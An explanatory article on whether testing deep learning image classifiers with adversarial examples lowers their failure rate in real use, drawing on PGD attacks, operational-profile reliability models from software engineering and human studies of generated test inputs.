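# Does testing with adversarial examples make deep learning systems more reliable in use, and how can the gain be measured?

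## Adversarial examples, testing and reliability in use

A deep learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output is right for most of the examples. Such systems label photographs, transcribe speech and help to drive cars, but they also fail on inputs that look easy to a person. An adversarial example is an input found by deliberately searching for one that the model gets wrong, usually a slightly changed version of an input it handles correctly. Researchers test models by searching for adversarial examples, and developers then retrain the models on the examples found.

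Users of a photo app send it photos they have taken, not images constructed by a search algorithm. Retraining on the constructed images helps these users only if it lowers the failure rate on their own photos.

### How a search finds a failing input

In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel value in a photo of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

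The change is tiny but far from random. In ordinary training, the algorithm computes how the loss (a number for how wrong the output is) depends on the weights, and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An adversarial search leaves the weights alone. It computes how the loss depends on the pixels and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step:

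$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the photo, $y$ its correct label, $w$ the weights and $L$ the loss. Each pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever increases the loss. For a simple linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, these small changes shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which is large when $n$ is in the many thousands. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because it raises the output about as often as it lowers it.

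Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point close to the original image and apply

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ pulls the image back whenever a step has carried it outside that set. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, they let each pixel value move by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They took steps of 2, seven of them during training and 20 in their hardest test.

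Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For each batch of training pictures the algorithm runs PGD against the current weights, keeps the original correct labels, and then makes an ordinary weight update on the altered pictures. The search has to run again for every batch, since pictures that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Written as one objective, training looks for

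$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

that is, the weights with the smallest average loss when every picture $x$ comes with its most damaging allowed change $\delta$.

The network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures after normal training. Their adversarially trained network reached 87.3% on those pictures and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. Both figures have since risen. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for changes of this size reaches 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered pictures.

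### The failure rate that users experience

None of those percentages is a failure rate in use, because none of them depends on what users send. The missing ingredient is the operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes as a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, define it as a probability distribution $Q$ over all possible inputs: $Q(x)$ is the probability that the next input is $x$, and the probabilities sum to one. Write $\mathrm{fail}(x) = 1$ if the system gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The operational failure rate is then

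$$\theta = \sum_x Q(x)\cdot \mathrm{fail}(x)$$

and the probability of getting through $N$ uses without a failure is

$$R(N) = (1-\theta)^N.$$

With $\theta = 0.001$, a user has a 90% chance of 100 uses without a failure and a 37% chance of 1,000. The formula assumes that successive inputs are independent draws from $Q$, but a user's inputs are not quite independent, since someone who photographs a dim room tends to take several photos of it in a row.

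Even a program that gives the same photo the same label every time can be assigned a probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that the uncertainty comes from not knowing which inputs will arrive or which of them will make the program fail. The same program can therefore have different reliabilities for two people who use it differently.

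Suppose an app names the animal in a photo and only ever receives seven different photos. The figures are invented.

| Photo | $Q(x)$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass in daylight | 0.6000 | right | right |
| Cat on a sofa | 0.2500 | right | right |
| Dog blurred by motion | 0.1000 | wrong | right |
| Cat in a dark room | 0.0400 | wrong | right |
| Panda in a zoo | 0.0090 | right | right |
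| Panda behind wet glass | 0.0009 | right | wrong |
| Panda with crafted noise | 0.0001 | right | wrong |
| **Failure rate θ** | | **0.14** | **0.001** |

Model A fails 140 times as often as model B, but a tester who counts failing inputs would rate them equal because each fails on two photos. The chance of ten photos without a mistake is 22% for users of model A and 99% for users of model B.

The measure $\theta$ treats all failures alike, and Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore consequences. Where some errors are much worse than others, one can compute a separate $\theta$ for the severe ones. Ordinary test accuracy estimates $1-\theta$ only if the test pictures resemble what users send. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, point out that they often don't, because developers usually collect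 similar numbers of examples for every class. For example, a test set with as many pandas as dogs would overstate model A's reliability.

### Robustness, worst-case and probabilistic

Researchers who study adversarial examples mostly report robustness, meaning that the output stays correct when the input changes a little. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model gives to $x$, and let $I\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Adversarial robustness at $x$ concerns the worst change within a radius $\gamma$:

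$$AR(x,\gamma) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma} I\{f(x+\delta)=y\}$$

An input scores zero if the model fails at any point within the radius. The average score over a test set is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack such as PGD and count the inputs the model still gets right, though a stronger attack may lower that count.

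Probabilistic robustness replaces the worst change with a random one, from a stated distribution $P$ such as uniform noise within the radius:

$$PR(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[I\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big]$$

The two measures can differ greatly for the same network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models for *PRBench* and measured both. The table shows two of their CIFAR-10 networks, which both use the common ResNet-18 design. The benchmark computes probabilistic robustness only over pictures that the model originally classified correctly, so the last two rows show it multiplied by clean accuracy.

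| | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.85% | 83.83% |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 49.46% |
| Probabilistic robustness, uniform noise up to 0.03 | 97.64% | 99.63% |
| Probabilistic robustness, uniform noise up to 0.10 | 61.65% | 96.59% |
| Right before and after noise up to 0.03 | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| Right before and after noise up to 0.10 | 58.5% | 81.0% |

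PGD breaks every picture for the ordinary network, but random noise of up to 0.03 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) breaks fewer than 3% of the pictures it had right. The PGD-trained network is more robust by either measure. A user whose photos carry that mild noise should still prefer the ordinary network, because the PGD-trained one gets many more pictures wrong before any noise is added. With noise of up to 0.10, the preference reverses. The products leave out pictures that noise turns from wrong to right, but at 0.03 noise would have to correct more than half of the PGD-trained network's mistakes to change the verdict, and at 0.10 no number of corrections could change it. Robustness figures alone therefore can't show which network fails less often in use, because that also depends on how noisy the users' photos are, which is a fact about $Q$.

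Developers can also train for probabilistic robustness directly. The method in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) still generates adversarial examples but gives the least weight to those with the highest loss, so that training concentrates less on extreme cases. This improves the average result over the chosen noise, which may differ from the noise that users encounter.

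Zhao, Huang and colleagues' paper on reliability assessment illustrates a more basic gap between robustness and reliability with a classifier that labels every input "dog". No perturbation, random or worst-case, changes its output. In the invented app above, it would be right on the 70% of photos that show dogs and wrong on the rest, so $\theta = 0.30$, worse than either model in the table. Whether a robustness score reflects these errors depends on how the score is defined. The formulas above compare the output with the true label $y$, so the classifier scores zero on every cat photo. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) compares the output on the perturbed input with the output on the original one, so the classifier gets a perfect score.

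Something close to this has happened in practice. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up "always predicting a fixed class", which was the easiest way to be stable. Normal training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers.

Probabilistic robustness gives a measure of reliability under strict conditions. The average of $PR(x,\gamma)$ is exactly $1-\theta$ if it is computed with the true labels and if both the starting pictures and the perturbations are sampled as they occur in use. Most of the effort goes into meeting these conditions. Adversarial robustness can't be converted to $\theta$ in this way, because a minimum over perturbations contains no information about how often any of them occurs. It is instead relevant to security, where an attacker deliberately picks the worst input.

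### From a found failure to a lower failure rate

Frankl and colleagues raised this concern well before researchers began attacking image classifiers. They distinguish debug testing, which looks for inputs likely to cause failures regardless of how often those inputs occur in use, from operational testing, which draws inputs from the operational profile. Debug testing may find more failures, but if those failures hardly ever occur in operation, fixing them barely improves the software's reliability.

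Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, apply the argument to neural networks. They write that the leading methods for finding adversarial examples ignore the operational profile, so the testing budget is "likely to be wasted" on inputs that are unrealistic or that users almost never meet. They cite a 1984 study of conventional software by E. N. Adams, in which about a third of the bugs in some systems would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. They propose looking for operational adversarial examples, which have a relatively high chance of occurring in use, then retraining on them, estimating the new failure rate and repeating the process until the rate is low enough. They limit the proposal to natural disturbances such as noise, because a probability distribution is a poor model of an attacker's behaviour.

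The paper is a short research plan with no experiments, so the waste it describes is a prediction. Whether adversarial testing makes a system more reliable comes down to three questions:

1. Does the failure that the search found matter in use?
2. Does the repair work without breaking behaviour that was right before?
3. Can anyone measure the net change in $\theta$?

The first two make up a simple balance. If "fixed" means the inputs that failed before retraining and succeed after it, and "broken" means the reverse, then

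$$\theta_{\text{before}} - \theta_{\text{after}} = \sum_{x\ \text{fixed}} Q(x) \; - \sum_{x\ \text{broken}} Q(x).$$

If a search finds that model B in the invented app fails on the panda with crafted noise, and retraining fixes this, the failure rate falls from 0.0010 to 0.0009, which no user will notice. If the same retraining also makes the model fail on the cat in a dark room, the rate rises to 0.0409.

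On the first question, Goodfellow and colleagues, who made adversarial training practical, support Zhao and colleagues by describing their own training inputs as "unlikely to occur naturally". But in the same paper, training on those inputs cut the error on ordinary handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The difference is about ten images in a test set of 10,000, so it is weak evidence, but it does expose a flaw in the argument about waste, which assumes that correcting a failure on one input helps only with that input. Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for every input, so training on a failure that no user would ever meet can still change how the network handles the photos that users do send. Training can also make those results worse. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified fewer unaltered pictures correctly than the normally trained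 one.

Measurement is also hard because failures are rare. In 1,000 photos drawn from the profile, model B would fail once on average before the harmless repair and 0.9 times after it. A test of that size would be too small to detect this difference, though it would very probably detect the jump in the failure rate to 0.0409, or about 41 failures.

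## How finding and fixing failures changes the failure rate

Repairs to the invented app were easy to judge because the table listed every photo and how often users send it. Developers of a real system don't know where the remaining failures are or how often users will run into them, so they can't tell in advance how 1,000 tests and the resulting repairs will change θ. But they can calculate the average change from assumptions about how frequent the failures are and how easily a testing method finds them.

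In 1998, Frankl and colleagues compared testing methods for conventional software by the failure rate that remains after programmers have repaired every failure the tests exposed. Most earlier comparisons had used each method's chance of making a program fail at least once.

### One failure region

Frankl and colleagues use failure regions instead of the usual count of bugs. A failure region is a set of inputs whose failures a single repair would remove together. For example, photos of cats in dark rooms would form a failure region if one repair made the app right on all of them. Frankl and colleagues avoid counting bugs because programmers can correct the same failure in many different ways, so two teams given the same program might list different bugs.

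Suppose a program has just one failure region $F$. Its operational rate $q$ is the probability that a user's next input falls in the region, and its detection rate $d$ is the probability that one debug test does:

$$q = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x), \qquad d = \sum_{x \in F} V(x)$$

Here $Q$ is the operational profile and $V$ is the distribution that the debug tests come from. In adversarial testing, one test is one complete search, such as a run of PGD from one starting photo, and $V$ describes where those searches end. An operational tester draws inputs from $Q$, so the detection rate of an operational test is $q$.

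One debug test misses the region with probability $1-d$, and $T$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-d)^T$. In that case θ stays at $q$. Otherwise the developers see a failure and repair the region, and θ drops to zero. On average, this gives

$$E[\theta_{\text{debug}}] = q(1-d)^T, \qquad E[\theta_{\text{operational}}] = q(1-q)^T.$$

If dark-room cats are the app's only failure region and make up 4% of photos, the expected failure rate θ after 50 operational tests is 0.0052. After 50 tests with an attack, it is 0.0002 if the attack's detection rate is 10%, and 0.024 if the detection rate is 1%. With a single failure region and equal numbers of tests, debug testing gives a lower expected θ than operational testing exactly when its detection rate $d$ is greater than $q$, the region's share of photos in use.

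The numbers of tests are rarely equal in practice. If a budget pays for either $T_D$ debug tests or $T_R$ operational tests, debug testing leaves the lower expected θ when $(1-d)^{T_D} < (1-q)^{T_R}$. For small rates this is approximately

$$d\,T_D > q\,T_R.$$

A 20-step PGD search runs the network at least 20 times to produce one test, while an ordinary photo needs only one run. Based on computing alone, $d$ would have to be more than 20 times $q$ for adversarial testing to be worthwhile. But a person also has to label each new photo from a user, whereas an adversarial example keeps the label of the photo it started from. Where labelling is the main expense, adversarial tests may well be cheaper.

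### The debugger's nightmare

With several failure regions that don't overlap, θ is the sum of the operational rates of the regions still present. Region $i$ contributes $q_i$ if every test missed it and nothing if a test hit it, so the averages add up:

$$E[\theta_{\text{debug}}] = \sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T, \qquad E[\theta_{\text{operational}}] = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T$$

Debug testing is better if $d_i > q_i$ for every region. Frankl and colleagues think testers probably trust their methods because they believe this condition holds, but call it a very strong assumption. When it is false, debug testing can find many more failures and still deliver a worse program, an outcome they call the "debugger's nightmare".

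A hypothetical classifier has one large failure region, which users hit once in 1,000 inputs ($q = 10^{-3}$), and 1,000 tiny regions, each of which users hit once in ten million inputs ($q = 10^{-7}$). An adversarial attack finds each tiny region with probability $9\times10^{-4}$ per test, but the large one with probability only $10^{-6}$. These figures are invented, and the results are calculated from the two formulas.

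| | Adversarial testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first test fails | 90% | 0.11% |
| Regions repaired after 1,000 tests | 594 | 0.7 |
| Expected θ before testing | 0.00110 | 0.00110 |
| Expected θ after 1,000 tests | 0.00104 | 0.00047 |
| Fall in θ after 1,000 tests | 5.5% | 57% |
| Expected θ after 10,000 tests | 0.00099 | 0.00010 |

The adversarial testers make 594 repairs, but users would hardly notice, because all the tiny regions together account for only 9% of θ. Even repairing every one of them would leave the classifier almost as unreliable as before. The operational testers repair less than one region on average, but their 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of hitting the large region. If they hit it, repairing it brings θ down to about 0.0001. Otherwise θ stays near 0.0011. The 0.00047 in the table is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their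 probabilities.

The attack is about 800 times more likely than an operational test to cause a failure at the start. Its trouble is where it looks. Frankl and colleagues ask how a tester should divide a fixed total detection rate among the regions. Differentiating the formula for debug testing shows that a small increase in $d_i$ lowers the expected θ in proportion to

$$q_i(1-d_i)^{T-1}.$$

The best division of the detection rate therefore never gives a region a higher rate than another region that users hit more often. If there is time for only one test, the tester should put the whole detection rate on the largest region. As the number of tests grows, the best division becomes more even, because the tests will find the large regions anyway.

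In the example, this quantity is about 25,000 times greater for the large region than for a tiny one. Suppose the attack swapped its detection rates for the large region and just one of the tiny regions. The expected θ after 1,000 tests would be 0.00045, slightly better than with operational testing. The attack would still find about 594 regions, so counting the failures found would not distinguish it from the original attack.

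### When searching for failures pays

Frankl and colleagues also constructed a case in which debug testing leaves the program more reliable although it is less likely to reveal a failure. A program has 20 failure regions, one with an operational rate of $10^{-3}$ and 19 with rates of $10^{-4}$, so θ starts at 0.0029. The debug tester divides the inputs into 20 groups, each containing one region, and spends 20 of 400 tests on each group. A test in the right group has a 5% chance of hitting the large region. For the small regions the chance is only $10^{-5}$. The expected failure rates are then

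$$E[\theta_{\text{debug}}] = 10^{-3}(0.95)^{20} + 19\cdot10^{-4}(1-10^{-5})^{20} \approx 0.00226$$

$$E[\theta_{\text{operational}}] = 10^{-3}(0.999)^{400} + 19\cdot10^{-4}(0.9999)^{400} \approx 0.00250$$

Operational testing has a 69% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 64% for debug testing, but a failure in debug testing almost always comes from the region that matters most.

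Debug testing loses its advantage after about 1,318 tests, when both methods reach an expected θ of 0.00193. By then it has almost certainly removed the large region and has little chance of finding the others. After 10,000 tests its expected θ is still 0.0019, while operational testing has reduced it to 0.0007. Frankl and colleagues admit that the case looks contrived and that the difference at 400 tests is small, but they could not find a simpler example.

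Debug testing has a much clearer advantage once a system is very reliable. Suppose the only remaining failure region has an operational rate of $10^{-7}$. A hundred thousand operational tests have a 1% chance of hitting it, whereas the same number of tests using an attack with a detection rate of $10^{-4}$ would almost certainly find it. A rate of $10^{-7}$ may still matter, because a service that labels a billion photos a day would make 100 mistakes a day. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an even stricter requirement for civil transport aircraft, fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour.

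According to Frankl and colleagues, debug testing is the only method that offers any hope of further improvement in such cases, but it may find only failures too rare to be worth repairing, or none at all. Debug testing also cannot show that a system has reached such a low failure rate. Showing that would take an infeasible amount of operational testing.

Testers can also use both methods on the same system. If they run $T_R$ operational tests and $T_D$ debug tests, region $i$ remains with probability $(1-q_i)^{T_R}(1-d_i)^{T_D}$. In the nightmare example, splitting 10,000 tests evenly between the two methods reduces the expected θ to 0.000008, about a thirteenth of what operational testing alone leaves and less than a hundredth of what the attack alone leaves. The operational tests remove the large region, and the attack removes the tiny ones. But with only 1,000 tests, an even split leaves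 0.00067, which is worse than operational testing alone, because 500 operational tests too often miss the large region.

The order of the tests does not affect the result of this formula, but in practice a tester learns from the early results. *A Software Reliability Model Combining Representative and Directed Testing* (Mitchell, 2001) proposes using representative tests first, while they still reveal failures at a high rate, and directed tests later.

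### How rare real bugs are

How closely real programs resemble the nightmare depends on how much their bugs' failure rates vary in operation. The best-known data come from Adams's 1984 study of IBM's large system software. Littlewood and Strigini and Zhao and colleagues say that about a third of the bugs in that study would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, puts the share at more than 60%. These figures conflict, but even if the lower one is right, a very large number of bugs hardly affected anyone.

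The 5,000 years are the total running time across all machines. On 10,000 machines running continuously, a bug of this kind would appear somewhere about twice a year, but the average owner would never see it. Littlewood notes that the systems contained many thousands of such bugs but were still acceptably reliable. Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a relatively small number of frequent bugs, which users ran into early in a program's life. Adams thought that for most bugs discovered after long use, the typical customer would do better to wait for a problem than to install the fix as a precaution.

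The evidence is old and limited. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the IBM data set tiny but says it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged customers by machine usage. Without usage data, a list of bugs isn't enough to calculate failure rates in operation.

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, use Adams's data to explain why large programs improve so slowly. For a small $q$, the chance that a region survives $T$ operational tests is about $e^{-qT}$, which falls quickly once $T$ exceeds $1/q$. A large program has regions of many sizes, however. Suppose that the number of regions with rates between $q$ and $q + dq$ is $(k/q)\,dq$ for some constant $k$, so that there are as many between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ as between $10^{-5}$ and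 $10^{-4}$. Then

$$E[\theta] \approx \int q\cdot\frac{k}{q}\,e^{-qT}\,dq \approx \frac{k}{T}.$$

The total number of tests must therefore double each time θ is halved. Brady and colleagues report that Adams's figures fit this distribution at the lower rates, but that frequent bugs become scarce somewhat faster than it predicts.

Improvement can be slower still. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. The estimate had risen less than fourfold while the total running time had risen nearly twelvefold.

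These programs were written line by line, so their mix of large and small failure regions may differ from a neural network's. If the mix is similar, most of the regions an attack could find would be too small to be worth finding, and operational testing would soon find the large ones.

### The spread behind the average

A tester chooses a method before knowing what failures a program contains. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the effectiveness of testing methods in improving programs*, account for this by extending the model to a population of programs that the same developers might have written. They give each possible failure region some probability of being present in a given program, and calculate how θ varies across the population after testing.

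The main example has ten possible large regions, each with an operational rate of 0.002 and a 10% chance of being present. It also has 20 possible small regions, each with a rate of 0.00002 and a 90% chance of being present. Each debug test has a probability of 0.000135 of finding any given region that is present, whether large or small.

| Tests | Mean θ, operational | Mean θ, debug | Programs with a large region left, operational | Programs with a large region left, debug |
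|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00236 | 0.00236 | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.00031 | 0.00078 | under 0.001% | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | almost none | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 | almost none | 1.2% |

After 16,384 tests, the two methods are equally good on average, but about one debug-tested program in ten still has a large failure region and is roughly as unreliable as the average untested program. Doubling the number of tests makes debug testing clearly better on average but still leaves about one program in 80 that unreliable. A company that ships only one program, or one version of a model, might reasonably prefer the other method because of this risk, despite its worse average.

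The difference arises because operational testing limits how much any one region can add to the expected θ. After $T$ operational tests, a region contributes $q(1-q)^T$, which is never more than about $0.37/T$, whatever the value of $q$. Tests drawn from the profile will probably hit a region that users often hit, and a region that users seldom hit adds little to θ if it survives. Debug testing has no such limit, because a region with a high $q$ and a tiny $d$ can survive any realistic number of tests.

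Debug testing can lower the failure rate less than operational testing does, even when the tester knows where failures could occur. Pizza and Strigini imagine a debugger who knows the exact location of all 52 failure regions that a program might contain, but not their sizes or which ones are present. Testing one input from each region would remove all the failures in 52 tests. With fewer than 40 tests, though, operational testing gives a lower average failure rate. At 40 tests the averages are equal, but 21% of the debug-tested programs still have a large failure region, compared with 3.5% of the operationally tested ones.

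The gap widens when large regions tend to occur together. In a variant of the main example, one program in ten has all ten large regions and the rest have none. The chance that two or more large regions remain after 16,384 debug tests rises from 0.5% to 3%. Clusters like this seem plausible in neural networks, since a classifier trained almost entirely on daylight photos would probably fail on many kinds of dark scene.

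Frankl and colleagues show that a testing method can leave a lower expected failure rate than another and still be less likely to reach a given target. Their program has one failure region with a rate of 0.01 and five with rates of 0.001, and the target is a θ of 0.01 or less. Six debug tests, one aimed at each region, have a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. They leave an expected θ of 0.0124, compared with 0.0144 for six operational tests. But their chance of reaching the target is only 4.1%, compared with 5.8% for the operational tests, because they must find either the large region or all five small ones, and only one of the six is aimed at the large region.

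All these results come from small numerical examples, and Pizza and Strigini present their general conclusions as conjectures. Which method is better for a given product depends on its actual $q_i$ and $d_i$, which are hard to measure.

### Applying the model to neural networks

The formulas assume that testers notice every failure, which software engineers call having a perfect oracle. Adversarial testers can approximate one by using the starting photo's label, which is reliable as long as the search's changes are too small to alter what the photo shows. Operational testers need people to label each new photo, and labelling mistakes matter more as the model improves. If labellers are wrong about 1% of photos, a test of model B on 1,000 photos would produce about ten false alarms for every real failure, and retraining on the false alarms would teach the model wrong answers.

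The formula for operational testing also assumes that testers sample from the true profile. If they sample from a different one, the detection rate of region $i$ is no longer $q_i$, and they are in effect doing debug testing without meaning to. For example, a company that tests its app only on photos taken in the office will miss any failures on photos of cats in dark rooms.

The assumption that failure regions are disjoint and have fixed boundaries is harder to defend. Frankl and colleagues assume that every tester who sees a given failure makes the same repair and so removes the same region, an assumption they consider unrealistic even for ordinary programs. Developers repair a neural network by retraining all of it rather than editing a faulty line. Which failures disappear depends on the training data and settings, so nobody knows the boundaries of the failure region until the retraining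 is over.

Adversarial testing can do better than operational testing in this example if its repairs generalize. Suppose that each repair of a tiny region also had a 0.2% chance of removing the large region, because the network learned something more general. After about 594 repairs, the large region would have only a 30% chance of remaining, and the expected θ would be about 0.00035, better than the 0.00047 from operational testing. If retraining taught the network the correct answer only for the exact examples found, the result would be worse than the table shows, since each repair would remove only part of a region. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how far a repair generalizes, which the original model leaves out.

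The least realistic assumption is that repairs do no harm. Frankl and colleagues count a change as a fix only if the program still handles correctly every input that it handled correctly before. They considered modelling unsuccessful repairs but decided against it, to keep the effect of the testing method visible. This was already a simplification for conventional software. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, Linger describes products whose developers introduced new errors as fast as they fixed old ones, and says the most virulent errors usually came from fixes. Linger worked at an IBM centre that promoted an alternative to debugging, and so had a reason to stress the failures of debugging, but Adams also warned that fixes could cause new problems.

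Dropping the assumption brings back the balance of fixed and broken inputs. With $B$ for the total operational rate of the broken ones, the expected fall in θ is the rate removed minus the rate newly introduced:

$$\theta_{\text{before}} - E[\theta_{\text{after}}] = \sum_i q_i\big[1-(1-d_i)^T\big] - E[B]$$

For operational testing, $q_i$ again takes the place of $d_i$.

Some models of conventional software account for bad repairs by lowering the number of bugs removed. In one that Brady and colleagues mention, each failure found reduces the number of bugs by 0.85 instead of one. Counting bugs this way can miss the damage, because the new bug may cause failures much more often than the old one. If a repair removes a bug with a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ and has a 15% chance of creating one with a rate of $10^{-3}$, the number of bugs still falls by 0.85 on average, but the expected θ rises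 by about $1.5\times10^{-4}$, roughly 1,500 times the rate removed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that for safety-critical systems the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper bound.

New failures introduced by repairs can most easily cancel the gains from methods that find many rare failures. In the nightmare example, 594 adversarial repairs lower θ by $6.0\times10^{-5}$ in total, or about $10^{-7}$ each. If each repair introduced new failures at an average rate above $10^{-7}$, the repairs would raise θ overall. An operational repair lowers θ by $8.6\times10^{-4}$ on average, so it could introduce new failures at a rate several thousand times higher before it stopped reducing θ.

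Developers usually retrain on many adversarial examples at once, so it makes more sense to compare the total gain of $6.0\times10^{-5}$ with the harm from one round of retraining. That harm can be as large as the drop Mądry and colleagues measured, which was almost eight percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Programmers rerun their old tests after every change to catch bad fixes, and developers of neural networks can do the same with a fixed set of labelled photos. This will catch a loss of eight points, but probably not new failures at a rate of $6.0\times10^{-5}$. Failures at that rate would cancel the whole gain from adversarial testing in the example, yet they would affect, on average, fewer than one photo in a test set of 10,000.

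## How often adversarial examples occur in use

Repairing a failure region lowers θ by the region's operational rate $q$, which was given in the invented examples. A tester who finds an adversarial example for a real app has only a picture and a wrong label, and can't tell from them how often users will send similar pictures.

### Possible, valid, natural-looking and likely inputs

Researchers describe failing inputs in several ways that are easy to confuse:

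- An arbitrary worst-case perturbation only has to stay within a size limit and make the model fail. The crafted noise that PGD produces is an example.
- A valid input is one to which a person can confidently give a label from the task's own list. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, use this definition, under which a picture of a car is not a valid test of an animal classifier.
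- A natural-looking input could pass for an ordinary photo that nobody has edited.
- An operational adversarial example makes the model fail and also has a relatively high chance of occurring in use.

Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered image of a dog can remain recognisable and still look extremely unrealistic, so a valid input need not look natural. Natural-looking inputs can also be rare. Zhao and colleagues hold that every operational adversarial example is realistic, but that not every realistic one is operational. In the invented app, the panda behind wet glass is an unedited photo, yet only nine photos in 10,000 show one. Some common inputs are invalid. Users of an animal app will send it photos of chairs and the inside of a pocket, and developers have to decide which answers to those count as failures.

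Any one exact image has almost no chance of occurring. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, and if each can move up or down by as much as 8, the picture has up to $17^{3072}$ versions. It makes more sense to consider the whole neighbourhood of a photo $x$. The failures there have the operational rate

$$q = P(\text{input is near } x)\cdot P(\text{model fails}\mid\text{input is near } x).$$

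If one photo in 1,000 is close to $x$, and the model fails on 2% of the nearby versions that cameras produce, $q$ is 0.00002, or one input in 50,000. A successful attack shows that failing versions exist, but not what share of the nearby versions they make up or how often users send photos close to $x$. This is true even when people can't see the changes.

### What people make of generated failures

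Testers usually count a failure when the model's label differs from the label of the original image. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the number of such failures found with given resources is the most common measure of a testing method. But the count can include images that nobody can recognise, and images that the testing method has changed into pictures of something else.

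Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) checked this with 364 people in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. Their study used generative models, which turn a list of numbers into an image, and a search that changed the numbers until a classifier's answer changed. Two people then judged each image. The table shows the results for diffusion models, the most advanced generators in the study, with the larger of two step sizes.

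| Task | Apparent failures | Valid | Valid, original label still correct | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The valid counts leave out images on which the two judges disagreed, so the genuine shares may be somewhat too low. Even so, a tester who trusted the starting label would badly overstate the number of failures on house numbers but get the count for pizzas nearly right. Only genuine failures belong in the detection rate $d$, because the classifier may have labelled many of the other images correctly.

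Riccio and Tonella found the same problem in an earlier study with 220 people and five testing tools. People judged 90% of the house numbers produced by one tool, Sinvad, to be valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit, a 5. Another tool, DLFuzz, adds faint noise to existing pictures. At least 96% of its images were valid on all three datasets, the best result of any tool, but Riccio and Tonella think such noise would hardly ever appear in the field unless a camera malfunctioned. They consider tools of this type more relevant to security.

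Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, had 346 people rate real photos and photos altered by six attacks that change colours or use diffusion models instead of adding faint noise. None of the six produced images that people rated as close enough to unmodified photos. The standard was the collection that the photos came from, not an ideal of photographic quality, so an altered ImageNet photo could pass with the poor lighting and low resolution found in ImageNet. This standard is closer to an operational profile than a general idea of realism is, but it only tests whether an image could belong to the collection, not how many images like it users will send.

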